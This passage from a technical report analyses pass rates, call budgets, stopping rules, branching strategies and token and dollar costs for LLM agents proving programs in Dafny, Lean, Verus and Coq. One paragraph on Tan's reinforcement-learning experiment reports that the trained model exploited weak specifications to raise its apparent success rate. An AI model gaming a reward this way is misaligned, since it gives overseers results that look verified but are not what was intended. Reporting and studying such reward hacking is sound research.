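The formula is correct for a single task if the attempts are independent, but a benchmark's pass rate is an average over many tasks. If a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, p is 0.5 and the formula gives 97% after five attempts, but the pass rate stays at 50%. If pᵢ is the probability of solving task i, the expected pass rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all tasks. This is never higher than the formula's result for the average p, and it is much lower when tasks differ widely in difficulty.

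Part of this spread in DafnyBench comes from the 26.9% of programs that Dafny can verify without annotations. The best models passed about 37% of the remaining programs on the first attempt and 52% within five attempts. The formula gives 90% for five attempts, so many of the remaining programs must have been almost impossible for these models.

A likely reason is that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it has not learned that Dafny needs a certain assertion, it will leave the assertion out every time. Gaps like this seem common, because eight general proof hints added about ten points to DafnyPro's score on the same benchmark.

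The 2024 attempts were also not independent, because the model received Dafny's error messages after each failure. That feedback should have made later attempts better than fresh ones. Loughridge and colleagues conclude that the models either used the messages poorly or could not handle the task itself.

SAFE, the small model trained for Verus, provides a cleaner test of the formula because its samples were independent. Its success rate was 43.2% with one sample, from which the formula gives 99.7% with ten, but the actual rate with ten was 54.0%.

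Newer models gain more from a repair loop, but most of the gain on DafnyBench still comes early. Breen and colleagues plot AxDafny's pass rate over 15 attempts, although they state a limit of 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate was above 85.3% by the fifth attempt and ended at 92.7%, so the later attempts added less than 7.4 points. GPT-5.5 at medium effort had the same first-attempt pass rate as the best models of 2024 but finished more than 20 points higher, so the first-attempt rate poorly predicts how much a repair loop will add.

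On the competition problems that Breen and colleagues translated into Dafny, where the model writes the code as well as the proof, the pass rate rose steadily throughout the run at all three levels of difficulty. A limit of five attempts would capture most of the benefit on DafnyBench but would be too low for these problems.

### Pass rates by call budget in Lean

Yao made the most detailed measurements of this kind, testing models in two harnesses on the 423 Lean vericoding tasks from BigNum, VerifiedCogen and VERINA.

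The first was the original repair loop, with five attempts, reasoning turned off and the distortions described in the previous section. On each call, the model saw only its last failed attempt and could not look anything up.

Yao's second harness keeps all the model's previous attempts, searches and errors in one conversation that the model can see. It turns on reasoning at medium effort and gives the model two tools. One submits a candidate to Lean, and the other searches Lean's mathematics library by description or by the form of a theorem. If the model replies with text instead of using a tool, the harness sends it a message to continue. The run ends when Lean accepts a candidate or the model has used its call budget, K.

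| Model | Repair loop, 5 attempts | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 30 | K = 40 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 60.3% | 79.7% | 89.6% | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 36.6% | 44.0% | 48.7% | 54.1% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 22.5% | 28.1% | 34.0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 14.2% | 20.1% | 22.5% | 23.2% | 24.6% |

Many of these calls only searched the library. On tasks still unsolved, GPT-5.4 averaged 17.5 searches and 3.5 submissions over its first ten calls, often sending three searches at once. It submitted fewer candidates than the old loop allowed but solved more than twice as many tasks. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 2.1 searches and 7.9 submissions, and solved the fewest tasks.

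If each block of ten calls counts as one independent attempt, the formula gives GPT-5.4 a 99% success rate after 50 calls, close to the actual 95.0%. For GPT-5.4-mini it gives 90%, far above the actual 57.0%. GPT-5.4 could solve almost every task given enough calls, but many tasks were probably too hard for the smaller model.

Memorisation may have helped. Yao notes that GPT-5.4's stated knowledge cutoff, 31 August 2025, is just before the vericoding benchmark appeared, but that later training could have included that benchmark's tasks. VERINA had been public since May 2025, before the cutoff.

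### Which change made the difference

The rise from 24.6% to 60.3% combines the effects of reasoning, the continuing conversation and library search, which Yao did not test separately. These effects may depend on each other. For example, search results are more useful if they stay in the conversation.

In a thesis from the same laboratory, Tan ran GPT-5.3 Codex in a repair loop, with and without tools for searching the library and inspecting Lean's proof state. On 26 vericoding tasks chosen because an initial run had failed on them, the model solved 12 without tools and 6 with tools. On 187 VERINA tasks, it solved 117 without tools and 109 with tools.

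Tools alone may therefore explain little of Yao's improvement. However, this comparison is also flawed because the runs with tools made fewer than half as many model calls (435 compared with 945 on VERINA), which gave the model fewer chances to correct its proofs. On 30 other tasks, taken from a cryptography library, the model solved 5 with tools and 3 without.

A newer experiment gives stronger evidence that more reasoning helps. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same ten Lean theorems about Rust programs and varied only the reasoning effort. GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, proved none at low or medium effort, 3 at high effort and 8 at each of the two settings above that. Claude Haiku 5.5 went from 8 at low effort to all 10 at medium. Six other models proved 9 or 10 at every setting, so they had little room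 to improve on this sample. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none at any setting.

### When to stop

A stopping rule should weigh the compute used by further calls against the number of tasks they are likely to solve. The table uses Yao's pass rates to estimate the number of calls per solution in each block of ten calls. The estimates count all ten calls for every task unsolved at the start of a block, so the true numbers are somewhat lower.

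| Calls | GPT-5.4: unsolved at start | Newly solved | Calls per solution | GPT-5.4-mini: unsolved at start | Newly solved | Calls per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 423 | 255 | 17 | 423 | 155 | 27 |
| 11–20 | 168 | 82 | 20 | 268 | 31 | 86 |
| 21–30 | 86 | 42 | 20 | 237 | 20 | 119 |
| 31–40 | 44 | 14 | 31 | 217 | 23 | 94 |
| 41–50 | 30 | 9 | 33 | 194 | 12 | 162 |

Let c be the average cost of the next block of calls on an unsolved task, and h the share of unsolved tasks that the block will solve. Each further success then costs about c / h. Continuing is worthwhile as long as c / h is less than both the value of a verified program and the cost of an alternative, such as a stronger model or a human expert.

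For GPT-5.4, h was still 30% in the last block, so stopping at 10 or 20 calls would have been a mistake unless calls were very expensive. For GPT-5.4-mini, h fell from 37% in the first block to 12% in the second. At that point, switching to a better model would probably have been cheaper than continuing.

The difficulty is that h can rise again after it has fallen. These are GPT-5.4's cumulative results on the 62 BigNum tasks:

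| Calls | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 9 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 31 | 42 | 50 | 52 | 53 | 54 |

Stopping at call 20 would have missed 34 of the 54 solutions, 22 of which came between calls 20 and 30. Progress had been slow after the first five calls, so someone who saw only the first 15 could easily have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

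Yao suggests that the model stuck to its first strategy for many calls before abandoning it. The curve could also have this shape if the proofs need many steps and each failed submission leaves lemmas and error messages that the next one can use. Yao did not test either explanation.

GPT-5.4-mini had no such late improvement, solving 8 BigNum tasks within 10 calls and only 11 within 50. A limit should therefore be based on a trial with the same model on similar tasks, and at least some of the trial runs should continue well past the point where progress seems to stop.

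Knowing whether the failed runs used up their budget also helps. *SeVerus* (2026), a Verus benchmark in which agents must prove more of a project's supporting lemmas at each level, capped spending at $5. Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol spent nearly that much on the hardest levels they solved, so the cap was partly responsible for their failures on harder levels. Luna never reached the cap, so raising it would not have helped.

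A single failure is weak evidence that a model can't do a task if its chance of success is near one half. The chance seems to be near one half for many levels of one project in *SeVerus*, where attempts switched between success and failure over a wide range of difficulty. If attempts on such a task are independent, three of them have an 87.5% chance of at least one success, so a few restarts are worthwhile.

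Some systems have a model decide when to stop. *ProofCoder* (2026) tests agents that verify software in Rocq and end an attempt when they judge that further search is unlikely to succeed. Tan's system has an evaluator that reads the errors and remaining goals, then chooses whether to repair the proof, split it into smaller claims or abandon it. A version designed to balance repair, splitting and evaluation solved 17 of the 26 difficult tasks with 5,104 model calls, while an earlier version with a large search budget solved 15 with 8,775. Other settings also changed, so the evaluator may not be responsible for the improvement.

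A model can also stop too early. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) describes a harness that keeps the model working until it has an accepted proof or reaches a fixed limit on time or spending. If the model ends its turn without an accepted proof, the harness sends it the latest errors and tells it to continue. BigNum gives a reason to prefer this approach, because deciding whether to stop based on recent progress might have ended many of its successful runs at call 15 or 20.

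### Branching or continuing

If a model can get stuck on one strategy, trying several might work better than continuing with the first. Yao tested two methods of *tree search*, which keeps several unfinished lines of work and chooses which to extend. In both, a parent model directs other model runs, called subagents, and all their calls count towards the same budget of 50.

The first method branches on partial proofs. The parent starts several subagents with different advice, and each can make up to five calls. Those that fail report what they tried and what stopped them. The parent can then use one of their partial proofs as the new starting point, or return to an earlier one, before it starts more subagents.

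The second method branches whole conversations. The parent starts one subagent with up to ten calls. If the subagent fails, the parent can let it continue or start a new one with different advice. In the final version, a new subagent usually inherits an earlier one's complete conversation, including its searches and errors.

The table compares both methods with the plain agent, which simply continues one conversation, for GPT-5.4.

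| Method | All tasks, K = 10 | All tasks, K = 50 | BigNum, K = 10 | BigNum, K = 20 | BigNum, K = 30 | BigNum, K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing one conversation | 60.3% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 32.3% | 67.7% | 87.1% |
| Branching on partial proofs | 43.7% | 67.8% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 22.6% | 32.3% |
| Branching on conversations | 56.5% | 88.2% | 22.6% | 35.5% | 51.6% | 72.6% |

Branching on partial proofs did much worse than continuing. The subagents had not seen the results of earlier library searches, so they spent most of their five calls repeating those searches and submitted only about one candidate each. When the parent could resume old subagents, the pass rate at 50 calls fell slightly, from 67.8% to 66.4%.

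The first version of the second method started new subagents with an empty conversation history and had a success rate of 81.8%. Letting them inherit an earlier conversation, and advising the parent to use this option, raised the rate to 88.2%. This is some evidence that the continuing conversation also contributed to the plain agent's success.

Branching on conversations beat the plain agent only early in the BigNum runs. It led by two tasks at both ten and 20 calls, which could be due to chance. It did better when Yao compared the methods by tokens instead of calls, because its early calls used fewer tokens. It had solved 51.6% of the tasks at an average of 101,000 unique tokens per task, while the plain agent had solved 32.3% at 94,000. The plain agent overtook it at about 120,000.

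Yao's explanation is that a parent can find a workable strategy sooner, but each of its decisions may interrupt a subagent that was making progress. The choice of method mattered less with GPT-5.4-mini. At 50 calls, it solved 57.0% of all tasks by continuing, 54.8% by branching on conversations and 49.6% by branching on partial proofs. On BigNum, it had solved two more tasks after ten calls by branching on conversations than by continuing, but after 50 calls it had solved 11 with each method.

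Splitting a proof into smaller claims is another way to use a large budget. Tan's strongest system did this recursively and solved 18 of the 26 difficult tasks, compared with 12 for plain repair. It made 3,231 model calls, compared with 159 for plain repair, or about 500 extra calls for each extra task solved. Tan did not test plain repair with a similar number of calls, so it is unclear whether splitting proofs works better than running plain repair for longer. The same approach solved only 2 of the 30 cryptography tasks, fewer than plain repair with or without tools.

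For a model like GPT-5.4, a single long conversation is a sensible default. Branching may be worth trying when the token budget is tight and the first strategy often fails.

### Newer models need fewer attempts

All the models in Yao's experiments came out before June 2026, and newer ones can succeed with far fewer submissions. Serbanuta and colleagues at the software verification company Asymptotic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on VeriContest, a set of 1,007 competitive programming problems with Rust solutions and Verus specifications. Their tool translates the programs and specifications into Lean, which gives 1,325 theorems to prove. The agent had three hours and up to 40 official checks per theorem.

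| Official check | Theorems proved | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 944 | 71.2% |
| Second | 238 | 89.2% |
| Third | 89 | 95.9% |
| Fourth to seventh | 54 | 100% |

These numbers are close to the formula's predictions. With p at 0.712, the formula gives 91.7% after two checks and 97.6% after three. It works here because Opus 5.5 could prove every theorem. Theorems it could never prove would have kept the success rate below the predictions.

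Opus 5.5 could run Lean without limit between official checks and did most of its revision there, so the table does not mean that it usually found a proof on its first try. The limit of 40 official checks had no effect, since no theorem needed more than seven. The hardest theorems took longer than the easiest but did not need more checks. For an agent like this, a limit on time or spending controls the amount of work better than a limit on official checks.

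The task was also to prove existing code rather than write it, so the 100% is not directly comparable with GPT-5.4's 95.0% on vericoding. In the original Verus version of the task, GPT-5.5 proved 13.95% of VeriContest's problems with a single answer and no repair. The gap between 13.95% and 100% has several causes, since Opus 5.5 is newer and had tools, many revisions and a different verifier. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 with Verus on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it proved all but one.

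The harness still matters for recent models. Lwin tested GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort on 100 theorems from Lean software projects, with a nominal limit of eight samples and three runs of Lean per sample. The model proved 67 in the OpenCode agent, 93 in OpenAI's Codex, and all 100 when Lwin's harness was added to Codex. The actual budgets differed, and some totals include later retries, but a limit that works well in one agent may still be far too low in another.

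Fresh samples can also keep failing on a task that the model can solve. In plain Claude Code, eight samples from Claude Opus 5 at low effort failed on one of Lwin's tasks, but the same model solved it in Lwin's harness.

A user can pass a model's failed attempts to a stronger model instead of giving the first model more attempts. Serbanuta and colleagues ran all 1,325 theorems again, starting with GPT-6 Luna at its second-highest effort setting and a limit of ten official checks. Luna proved 1,146, and Opus 5.5 proved the other 179, starting from Luna's failed attempts. The recorded cost was about a third of the Opus-only run's, although the 179 theorems cost about 9% more than they had with Opus alone. The median time per proof rose from 3 minutes to 32, partly because of interruptions and abandoned attempts.

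The order of the models matters. In Yao's ten-call runs, GPT-5.4 solved 255 tasks, and five weaker models together solved only 8 that it had missed, none of them in BigNum.

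## Counting tokens and money per verified program

Yao published spending and token counts for six models on the same 423 Lean vericoding tasks, so these runs are a good starting point for estimating the cost per verified program.

### Six models with ten calls per task

In Yao's newer harness, with ten calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 255 tasks. The run cost $65.06 and used 10.9 million unique tokens, including failures, or about $0.26 and 43,000 tokens per verified program.

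| Model | Tasks solved | Spending | Unique tokens | Cost per verified program | Tokens per verified program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 255 (60.3%) | $65.06 | 10.9M | $0.26 | 43,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 155 (36.6%) | $25.88 | 11.4M | $0.17 | 74,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 125 (29.6%) | $41.10 | 5.9M | $0.33 | 47,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 (22.5%) | $16.42 | 6.3M | $0.17 | 66,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 (19.4%) | $9.54 | 4.4M | $0.12 | 54,000 |
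| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60 (14.2%) | $2.23 | 2.7M | $0.04 | 45,000 |

The number of tokens per verified program differs by less than a factor of two, but the cost differs by a factor of nearly nine, so most of the difference in cost comes from the price per token.

GPT-5.4-mini used more tokens than GPT-5.4 and solved 100 fewer tasks. Both models reason for longer on problems that are harder for them. Yao suggests that the smaller model spent longer on the same problems, often without solving them.

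The set-up can affect the cost per verified program more than the model's price does. In the original repair loop with reasoning turned off, Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $12.36 and solved four tasks, or $3.09 per solved task, which is more than 25 times its cost in the newer harness. GPT-5.4-mini cost $3.57 in the old loop and solved nothing, so its cost per verified program is undefined. GPT-5.4 cost $0.23 per verified program there, slightly less than in the newer harness, but it solved only 104 tasks.

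### Why the cheapest figure misleads

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average of four cents covers the 60 tasks it solved, most of which were easy. Only two came from BigNum, the hardest of the three problem sets. GPT-5.4's average covers 195 more solutions, many of them to harder problems. Flash-Lite could not produce those additional solutions at four cents each, because even with 50 calls per task it solved only 104 tasks, still including just two from BigNum.

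A fairer comparison puts a price on the failures. Let S be total spending, N the number of tasks, n the number solved and H the cost of dealing with an unsolved task in some other way, such as paying a person to prove it. The total cost is then:

S + (N − n) × H

The total cost is $65.06 + 168H for GPT-5.4 and $2.23 + 363H for Flash-Lite, where H is the cost of the alternative. The two totals are equal when H is about $0.32, and GPT-5.4 is cheaper overall when H is higher. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, $0.32 pays for about 20 seconds of a person's time.

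Running Flash-Lite first and giving GPT-5.4 the remaining tasks would save little. GPT-5.4 cost an average of 15 cents per task attempted, so skipping 60 tasks of average cost would save about $9. Running Flash-Lite costs $2.23, so the net saving would be about $7 out of $65, and probably less because easy tasks cost GPT-5.4 less than average. The same approach saved far more on VeriContest, where the cheaper model could prove most of the theorems.

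### Raising the budget from 10 calls to 50

GPT-5.4 solved 255 of the 423 tasks with 10 calls per task and 402 with 50. Its average use rose from 26,000 to 52,000 unique tokens per task, or about 11 million more tokens across all the tasks. That is about 75,000 more tokens for each of the 147 extra solutions, compared with an average of 55,000 tokens per solution over all 402.

Yao does not give dollar costs for 50 calls, so the estimates below use each model's average price per token in the ten-call runs (about $6 per million tokens for GPT-5.4).

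| Model | Solved with 10 calls | Solved with 50 calls | Tokens per extra solution | Estimated cost per extra solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 255 | 402 | 75,000 | $0.45 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 155 | 241 | 380,000 | $0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 161 | 210,000 | $0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60 | 104 | 190,000 | $0.16 |

With ten calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini cost about a third less per verified program than GPT-5.4. With 50 calls it cost more, about $0.42 compared with $0.33, because so much of the money went to tasks it never solved.

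GPT-5.4 used a fairly steady number of tokens for each additional solution: about 77,000 in calls 11–20, 70,000 in calls 21–30 and 90,000 in calls 31–40. The published averages are too rounded to give a useful figure for the last ten calls. The number of calls per additional solution rose faster than the number of tokens, because each later call added less new text. These figures count only unique tokens, so they exclude the model's rereading of the conversation, which gets longer with each call.

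### Tokens by problem set

The averages also depend heavily on the mix of problems. This table gives tokens per verified program for each of the three sets.

| Problem set | GPT-5.4, 10 calls | GPT-5.4, 50 calls | GPT-5.4-mini, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiedCogen | 25,000 | 30,000 | 104,000 |
| VERINA | 43,000 | 47,000 | 177,000 |
| BigNum | 238,000 | 160,000 | 1,170,000 |
| All | 43,000 | 55,000 | 184,000 |

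At $6 per million tokens, GPT-5.4's 50-call figures come to about $0.18 on VerifiedCogen, $0.28 on VERINA and $0.95 on BigNum. A budget for BigNum-like problems based on the overall average would underestimate the cost by a factor of about three.

BigNum is the only set on which a larger budget reduced the number of tokens used per solution. GPT-5.4 used 238,000 tokens per solution with a limit of ten calls, about 290,000 with a limit of 20, and 160,000 with a limit of 50. The drop at 50 occurred because most of the solutions came after call 20.

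For a different mix of tasks, the estimated number of tokens per solution is the expected total for all tasks divided by the expected number of solutions. For 50 tasks like VerifiedCogen and 50 like BigNum, GPT-5.4's 50-call averages are 29,000 and 139,000 tokens per task, or 8.4 million in total. Its pass rates of 96.5% and 87.1% give about 92 solutions, or 91,000 tokens per solution.

### What these costs leave out

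Yao multiplied unique tokens by the providers' list prices, which leaves out the cost of reprocessing the conversation. Providers save their processing of earlier text in a *cache* so that the model does not have to repeat it in full on the next call. They usually charge about a tenth of the normal input price for cached text.

The small charge for rereading earlier text recurs on every call. If a conversation grows evenly over k calls, the model rereads half of the final text per call on average, which is equivalent to rereading all of it k/2 times. At a tenth of the normal price, this adds k/20 of the cost of reading the full text once. Ten calls therefore add 50%, and 50 calls add 250%.

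The effect on GPT-5.4's ten-call figure is small. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's prices per million tokens as $2.50 for new input, $0.25 for cached input and $15 for output. At those prices, $65.06 for 10.9 million tokens implies about $20 of input and $45 of output. Adding half the input cost brings the total to about $75, which raises the cost per verified program from $0.26 to $0.29.

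Rereading earlier tokens can roughly double the cost of a long run. If a conversation grows evenly to 140,000 tokens over 50 calls, which is close to GPT-5.4's average on BigNum, the model rereads about 3.5 million tokens. That costs about $0.88, roughly as much as all the new tokens in the conversation.

Cached reading is the largest cost in general coding. Zhu and colleagues recorded 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in 4,265 sessions costing about $40,400 at list prices. Cached reading made up 59.5% of the cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. In a typical call, the model reread about 119,000 tokens, received 875 new ones and wrote 214. By the estimate above, cached reading was only about 13% of GPT-5.4's cost in the ten-call Lean runs, where conversations were much shorter. The cost breakdown for an agent proving code inside a large repository will probably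 be closer to the developers'.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found the same pattern on 500 GitHub issues. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading cached tokens was the largest cost at every stage, from setup to the final checks.

Each of eight models attempted every issue four times. A model's most expensive run on an issue typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and spending beyond a moderate level did not improve success. In the expensive runs, the agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Models also tended to use more tokens on issues they all failed than on issues they all solved.

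A model's prediction of its own cost is a poor basis for a budget. In the same experiments, predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low. A trial on a few dozen tasks should give a better estimate, especially if it includes repeated runs.

Cached text also expires if the next call comes too late. Zhu and colleagues found that 97.5% of input came from the cache when a call followed a tool's result, but only 84.4% when it followed a message from a person, because people often took longer to reply than the cache lasted. Reprocessing the expired text used 3.8 times as many tokens as the new input. An unattended proof run should avoid most of this reprocessing, unless the verifier runs for longer than the cache lasts. Anthropic also charges more to save text in the cache than to process ordinary input, at $3.75 rather than $3.00 per million tokens for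 Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The published costs use full list prices, but discounts could lower them. OpenAI and Google offer half-price processing to users who accept slower responses. Yao requested it where possible but did not always get it. At half price, GPT-5.4's cost would fall from $0.26 to $0.13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's would stay at $0.33 because it had no such option.

None of these figures include the cost of the computer that runs the verifier. Banerjee and colleagues used a machine with 16 processor cores and 90 GB of memory for their Dafny experiments. Running tools can also take longer than generating text. In the developers' sessions, tools accounted for about 60% of the time between a request and its completion, and the 4% of tool calls that lasted more than a minute made up 85% of all tool time. A few slow proof checks could similarly account for most of the tool time in a verification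 run.

For small programs, human time is probably the largest cost left out. At $60 an hour, one minute spent checking a specification costs $1, almost four times what GPT-5.4's tokens cost for an average verified program.

### Costs in Dafny, Verus and Coq

The table lists cost and time figures for the other languages, converted to cost per verified program where possible. Times are averages per attempted task unless marked otherwise.

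| Date | Language and task | Model and system | Solved | Cost or tokens | Time | Limit on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Dafny, generating training programs | GPT-4o, DafnySynth | 46 of 699 fully verified | $0.22 per fully verified program | – | The model chose its own programs |
| 2024 | Verus, annotating small programs | GPT-4o, AutoVerus | 137 of 150 | $0.27 and 33,000 tokens per verified program | 70 seconds | Old model and prices |
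| 2025 | Verus, whole data structures | o1, VeriStruct | 10 of 11 modules | Just over 20,000 tokens per module attempted | 5 minutes | The model also wrote the specifications |
| 2025 | Verus, VeruSAGE-Bench | GPT-5, structured agent | 56% | $0.93 per verified task | 12.7 minutes | Proofs from real systems |
| 2025 | Verus, VeruSAGE-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5, coding agent | 81% | $6.93 per verified task | 7.2 minutes | Proofs from real systems |
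| 2025 | Verus, VeruSAGE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5, coding agent | 94% | $14.50 per verified task | 15.3 minutes | Proofs from real systems |
| 2025 | Verus, 460 of these tasks without helper lemmas | Claude Opus 4.5, coding agent | 87% | $60 per verified task | – | The model had to find the lemmas |
| 2025 | Verus, unfinished proofs in Atmosphere | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 of 25 | $8.45 on average | 13.5 minutes | People had already written parts of many proofs |
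| 2026 | Verus, *SeVerus* | Claude Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol | – | Nearly $5 on the hardest levels solved | – | Close to the spending cap, not an average |
| 2026 | Coq, one transformation in CertiRocq | Claude Opus 4.6 | One chosen proof | Subscription, no separate price | About 96 hours in total | An expert guided the work |

The similarity between AutoVerus' $0.27 and GPT-5.4's $0.26 in Lean is a coincidence. AutoVerus added proofs to small existing programs at 2024 prices, while GPT-5.4 wrote both code and proofs in 2026. The newer Verus costs come from much larger proofs, so they do not show what the AutoVerus tasks would cost today.

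The three VeruSAGE-Bench rows with helper lemmas are comparable because they use the same tasks. In the structured agent, Opus 4.5 cost about $13 more per task attempted than GPT-5 and solved 38 percentage points more of the tasks. Opus 4.5 is the better choice if handling an unsolved proof another way costs more than about $35, and an expert's time could easily cost more than that for proofs of this size.

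Attempt counts are a poor substitute for token counts or dollar costs. Breen and colleagues report a limit of 20 attempts for the 92.7% result on DafnyBench, but no tokens, dollars or times. Each attempt takes more than one model call because of the notes and the reviewer. Twenty attempts could therefore take 40 or more calls, so the limit can't be compared directly with Yao's call budgets.

### Training a model or paying for each proof

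Training a small open model costs money upfront but can make each later proof cheaper. Tan tested this in Dafny by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming problems from the vericoding benchmark, with another 265 held out for testing.

Tan used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model receives a score for each answer and becomes more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. The main part of the score came from Dafny. A program earned 1 if it verified without changing the specification or using a forbidden shortcut, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise.

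For each task the model wrote eight programs, and the training method compared them with each other. If rᵢ is the score of program i, μ the average of the eight scores, σ their standard deviation and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero, the weight given to program i is:

(rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

If two programs verify and the other six only compile, the average score is 0.325, and the weights are about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each of the rest. Training then makes the two verified programs more likely and the others less likely.

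If all eight programs score the same, the model learns nothing from them, but the user still pays to generate and check them. This happens often with a weak model. At the initial success rate of 2.2%, about 84% of groups would contain no verified program even if all the tasks were equally hard. The small reward for compiling lets the model learn from some of these groups.

In the first results, the success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the model had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. The scoring rules stopped it from changing a specification but could not detect whether the original was too weak. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the model revise its programs using Dafny's error messages, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

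Tan used a machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and set the initial training for 30 passes through the 618 tasks, which would produce about 148,000 programs for Dafny to check. If renting one GPU costs $2 an hour, the machine costs $384 a day. One day of training would then cost as much as about 1,500 programs verified in Lean by GPT-5.4 at $0.26 each, or about 26 verified in Verus by Opus 4.5 at $14.50 each.

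This comparison flatters training, because the small model solves fewer tasks. A more realistic plan is to try the trained model first and send its failures to a general model. Let F be the cost of training, q the trained model's pass rate, t its cost per task and g the general model's cost per task. The plan pays for itself after this many tasks:

F / (q × g − t)

With q at 31.1%, g at $0.15 and t close to zero, one day of training pays for itself after about 8,000 tasks. The true number would be higher, since the tasks a small model can solve are probably also cheap for the general model. This is only a rough estimate because it combines a Dafny pass rate with a Lean cost. A small model trained to handle proofs that cost several dollars each would pay for itself much sooner, but a 31.1% pass rate on short programming exercises is little evidence that a small model could handle such proofs.

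Banerjee and colleagues trained their small Qwen models to copy the work of larger models, using about 31,000 examples collected from the larger models' attempts. The training cost should include the cost of generating those attempts. The 14B model's 70% on DafnyBench also required two trained versions, one for the first three attempts and another for the last two.

Tan's other approach, splitting proofs recursively in Lean, has no training cost but makes each proof more expensive. It solved 7 of 42 VERINA tasks that earlier runs had left unsolved. GPT-5.4's ten-call runs cost at least 1.5 cents per call. At that rate, the roughly 500 extra calls for each additional vericoding task solved would cost about $8. Extending GPT-5.4's runs from 10 calls to 50 cost only about $0.45 per additional solution, not counting cached reading, but Tan used a different model and chose tasks that model had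 already failed.

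## How difficulty and cost grow with program size

The costs in the previous section come from short programs and single functions. Budgeting for a larger program also requires an estimate of how quickly cost rises with size, which depends on how size is measured.

### Four measures of size

Program size can mean lines of code, the length of the specification, the length of the proof, or the number of parts that depend on one another, and a program that is small by one measure can be large by another. `SumFirst` needs only two lines of proof in Dafny, while a human-written Coq proof of Haskell's containers library took 8.9 lines per line of code, according to *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025).

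The measures also grow at different rates. The table compares the average task in Verus-Bench, which consists of small standalone programs, with the average task in VeruSAGE-Bench, which Yang and colleagues took from operating systems and other real projects. The number of helper lemmas roughly indicates how many parts of the proof depend on one another.

| Average per task | Verus-Bench | VeruSAGE-Bench | Ratio |
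|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the whole file | 52 | 954 | 18 |
| Lines of specification | 8 | 498 | 62 |
| Lines of human proof | 11 | 54 | 5 |
| Helper lemmas | 0.07 | 2.6 | 37 |

AutoVerus solved 91% of the smaller tasks with GPT-4o and 20% of the larger ones with o4-mini. Size probably explains much of this drop, but all four measures increased together, so the comparison can't show which matters most.

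### Program length and annotation in Dafny

Loughridge and colleagues sorted the DafnyBench programs into groups of nearly equal size, first by program length and again by amount of annotation text. The success rates of the 2024 models fell as either length or annotation increased, though these results appear only as plots. The most heavily annotated program has 6,019 characters of annotation, about 23 times the average.

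Loughridge and colleagues suggest that success rates drop on longer programs because these have more to verify and more dependencies between variables, functions and classes. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because some of the longest programs may have exceeded the output limit and many of the shortest probably verify without annotations.

The drop must be much smaller with current models. In 2026, AxDafny left only 57 of the 782 programs unsolved. Even if all 57 were in the longest quarter of the benchmark, AxDafny would still have solved about 71% of that quarter, a higher rate than Claude 3 Opus achieved on the whole benchmark in 2024. The same calculation applies to the most heavily annotated quarter.

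### Specification length and solution length

In their vericoding experiments, Bursuc and colleagues compared success with the length of the specification, the length of the model's solution, and the ratio of the two. Specification length was the weakest predictor. Solution length predicted success more clearly, with longer solutions failing more often, and the ratio showed a similar pattern.

A long specification is not necessarily hard to meet. Although extra postconditions give the model more to prove, it can assume any extra preconditions, and many long specifications consist mostly of helper definitions that need no proof. A short specification can also be very hard to meet, and Bursuc and colleagues give Fermat's Last Theorem as an extreme example. BigNum is a milder example. Its addition task takes about a dozen lines to state, but in Yao's 50-call runs, GPT-5.4 used about five times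 as many tokens per solution on BigNum as on VerifiedCogen.

The result for solution length is hard to interpret because it includes failed solutions, and failure can itself make a solution longer. A failed solution is the file from the last round of the repair loop, and by then the model may have added lemmas and assertions in response to several sets of error messages.

Harder tasks can also lead to both longer proofs and more failures, so longer solutions would fail more often even if their length did no harm. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that longer code has more room for mistakes, as it does when people write it. This is plausible, but telling a model to write shorter answers might not improve its success rate.

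Solution length can't help in planning a budget either, because it is unknown until the model has finished. Even a successful solution's length is a poor measure of how much proof the program needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs on VeruSAGE-Bench were usually much longer than the human ones. One contained 16 unnecessary lines, because Verus could derive the result directly from a single library lemma.

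Most vericoding tasks ask for one function and have solutions of under 100 lines, so the experiments provide little evidence about programs with thousands of lines.

### Proof length in Coq and Lean

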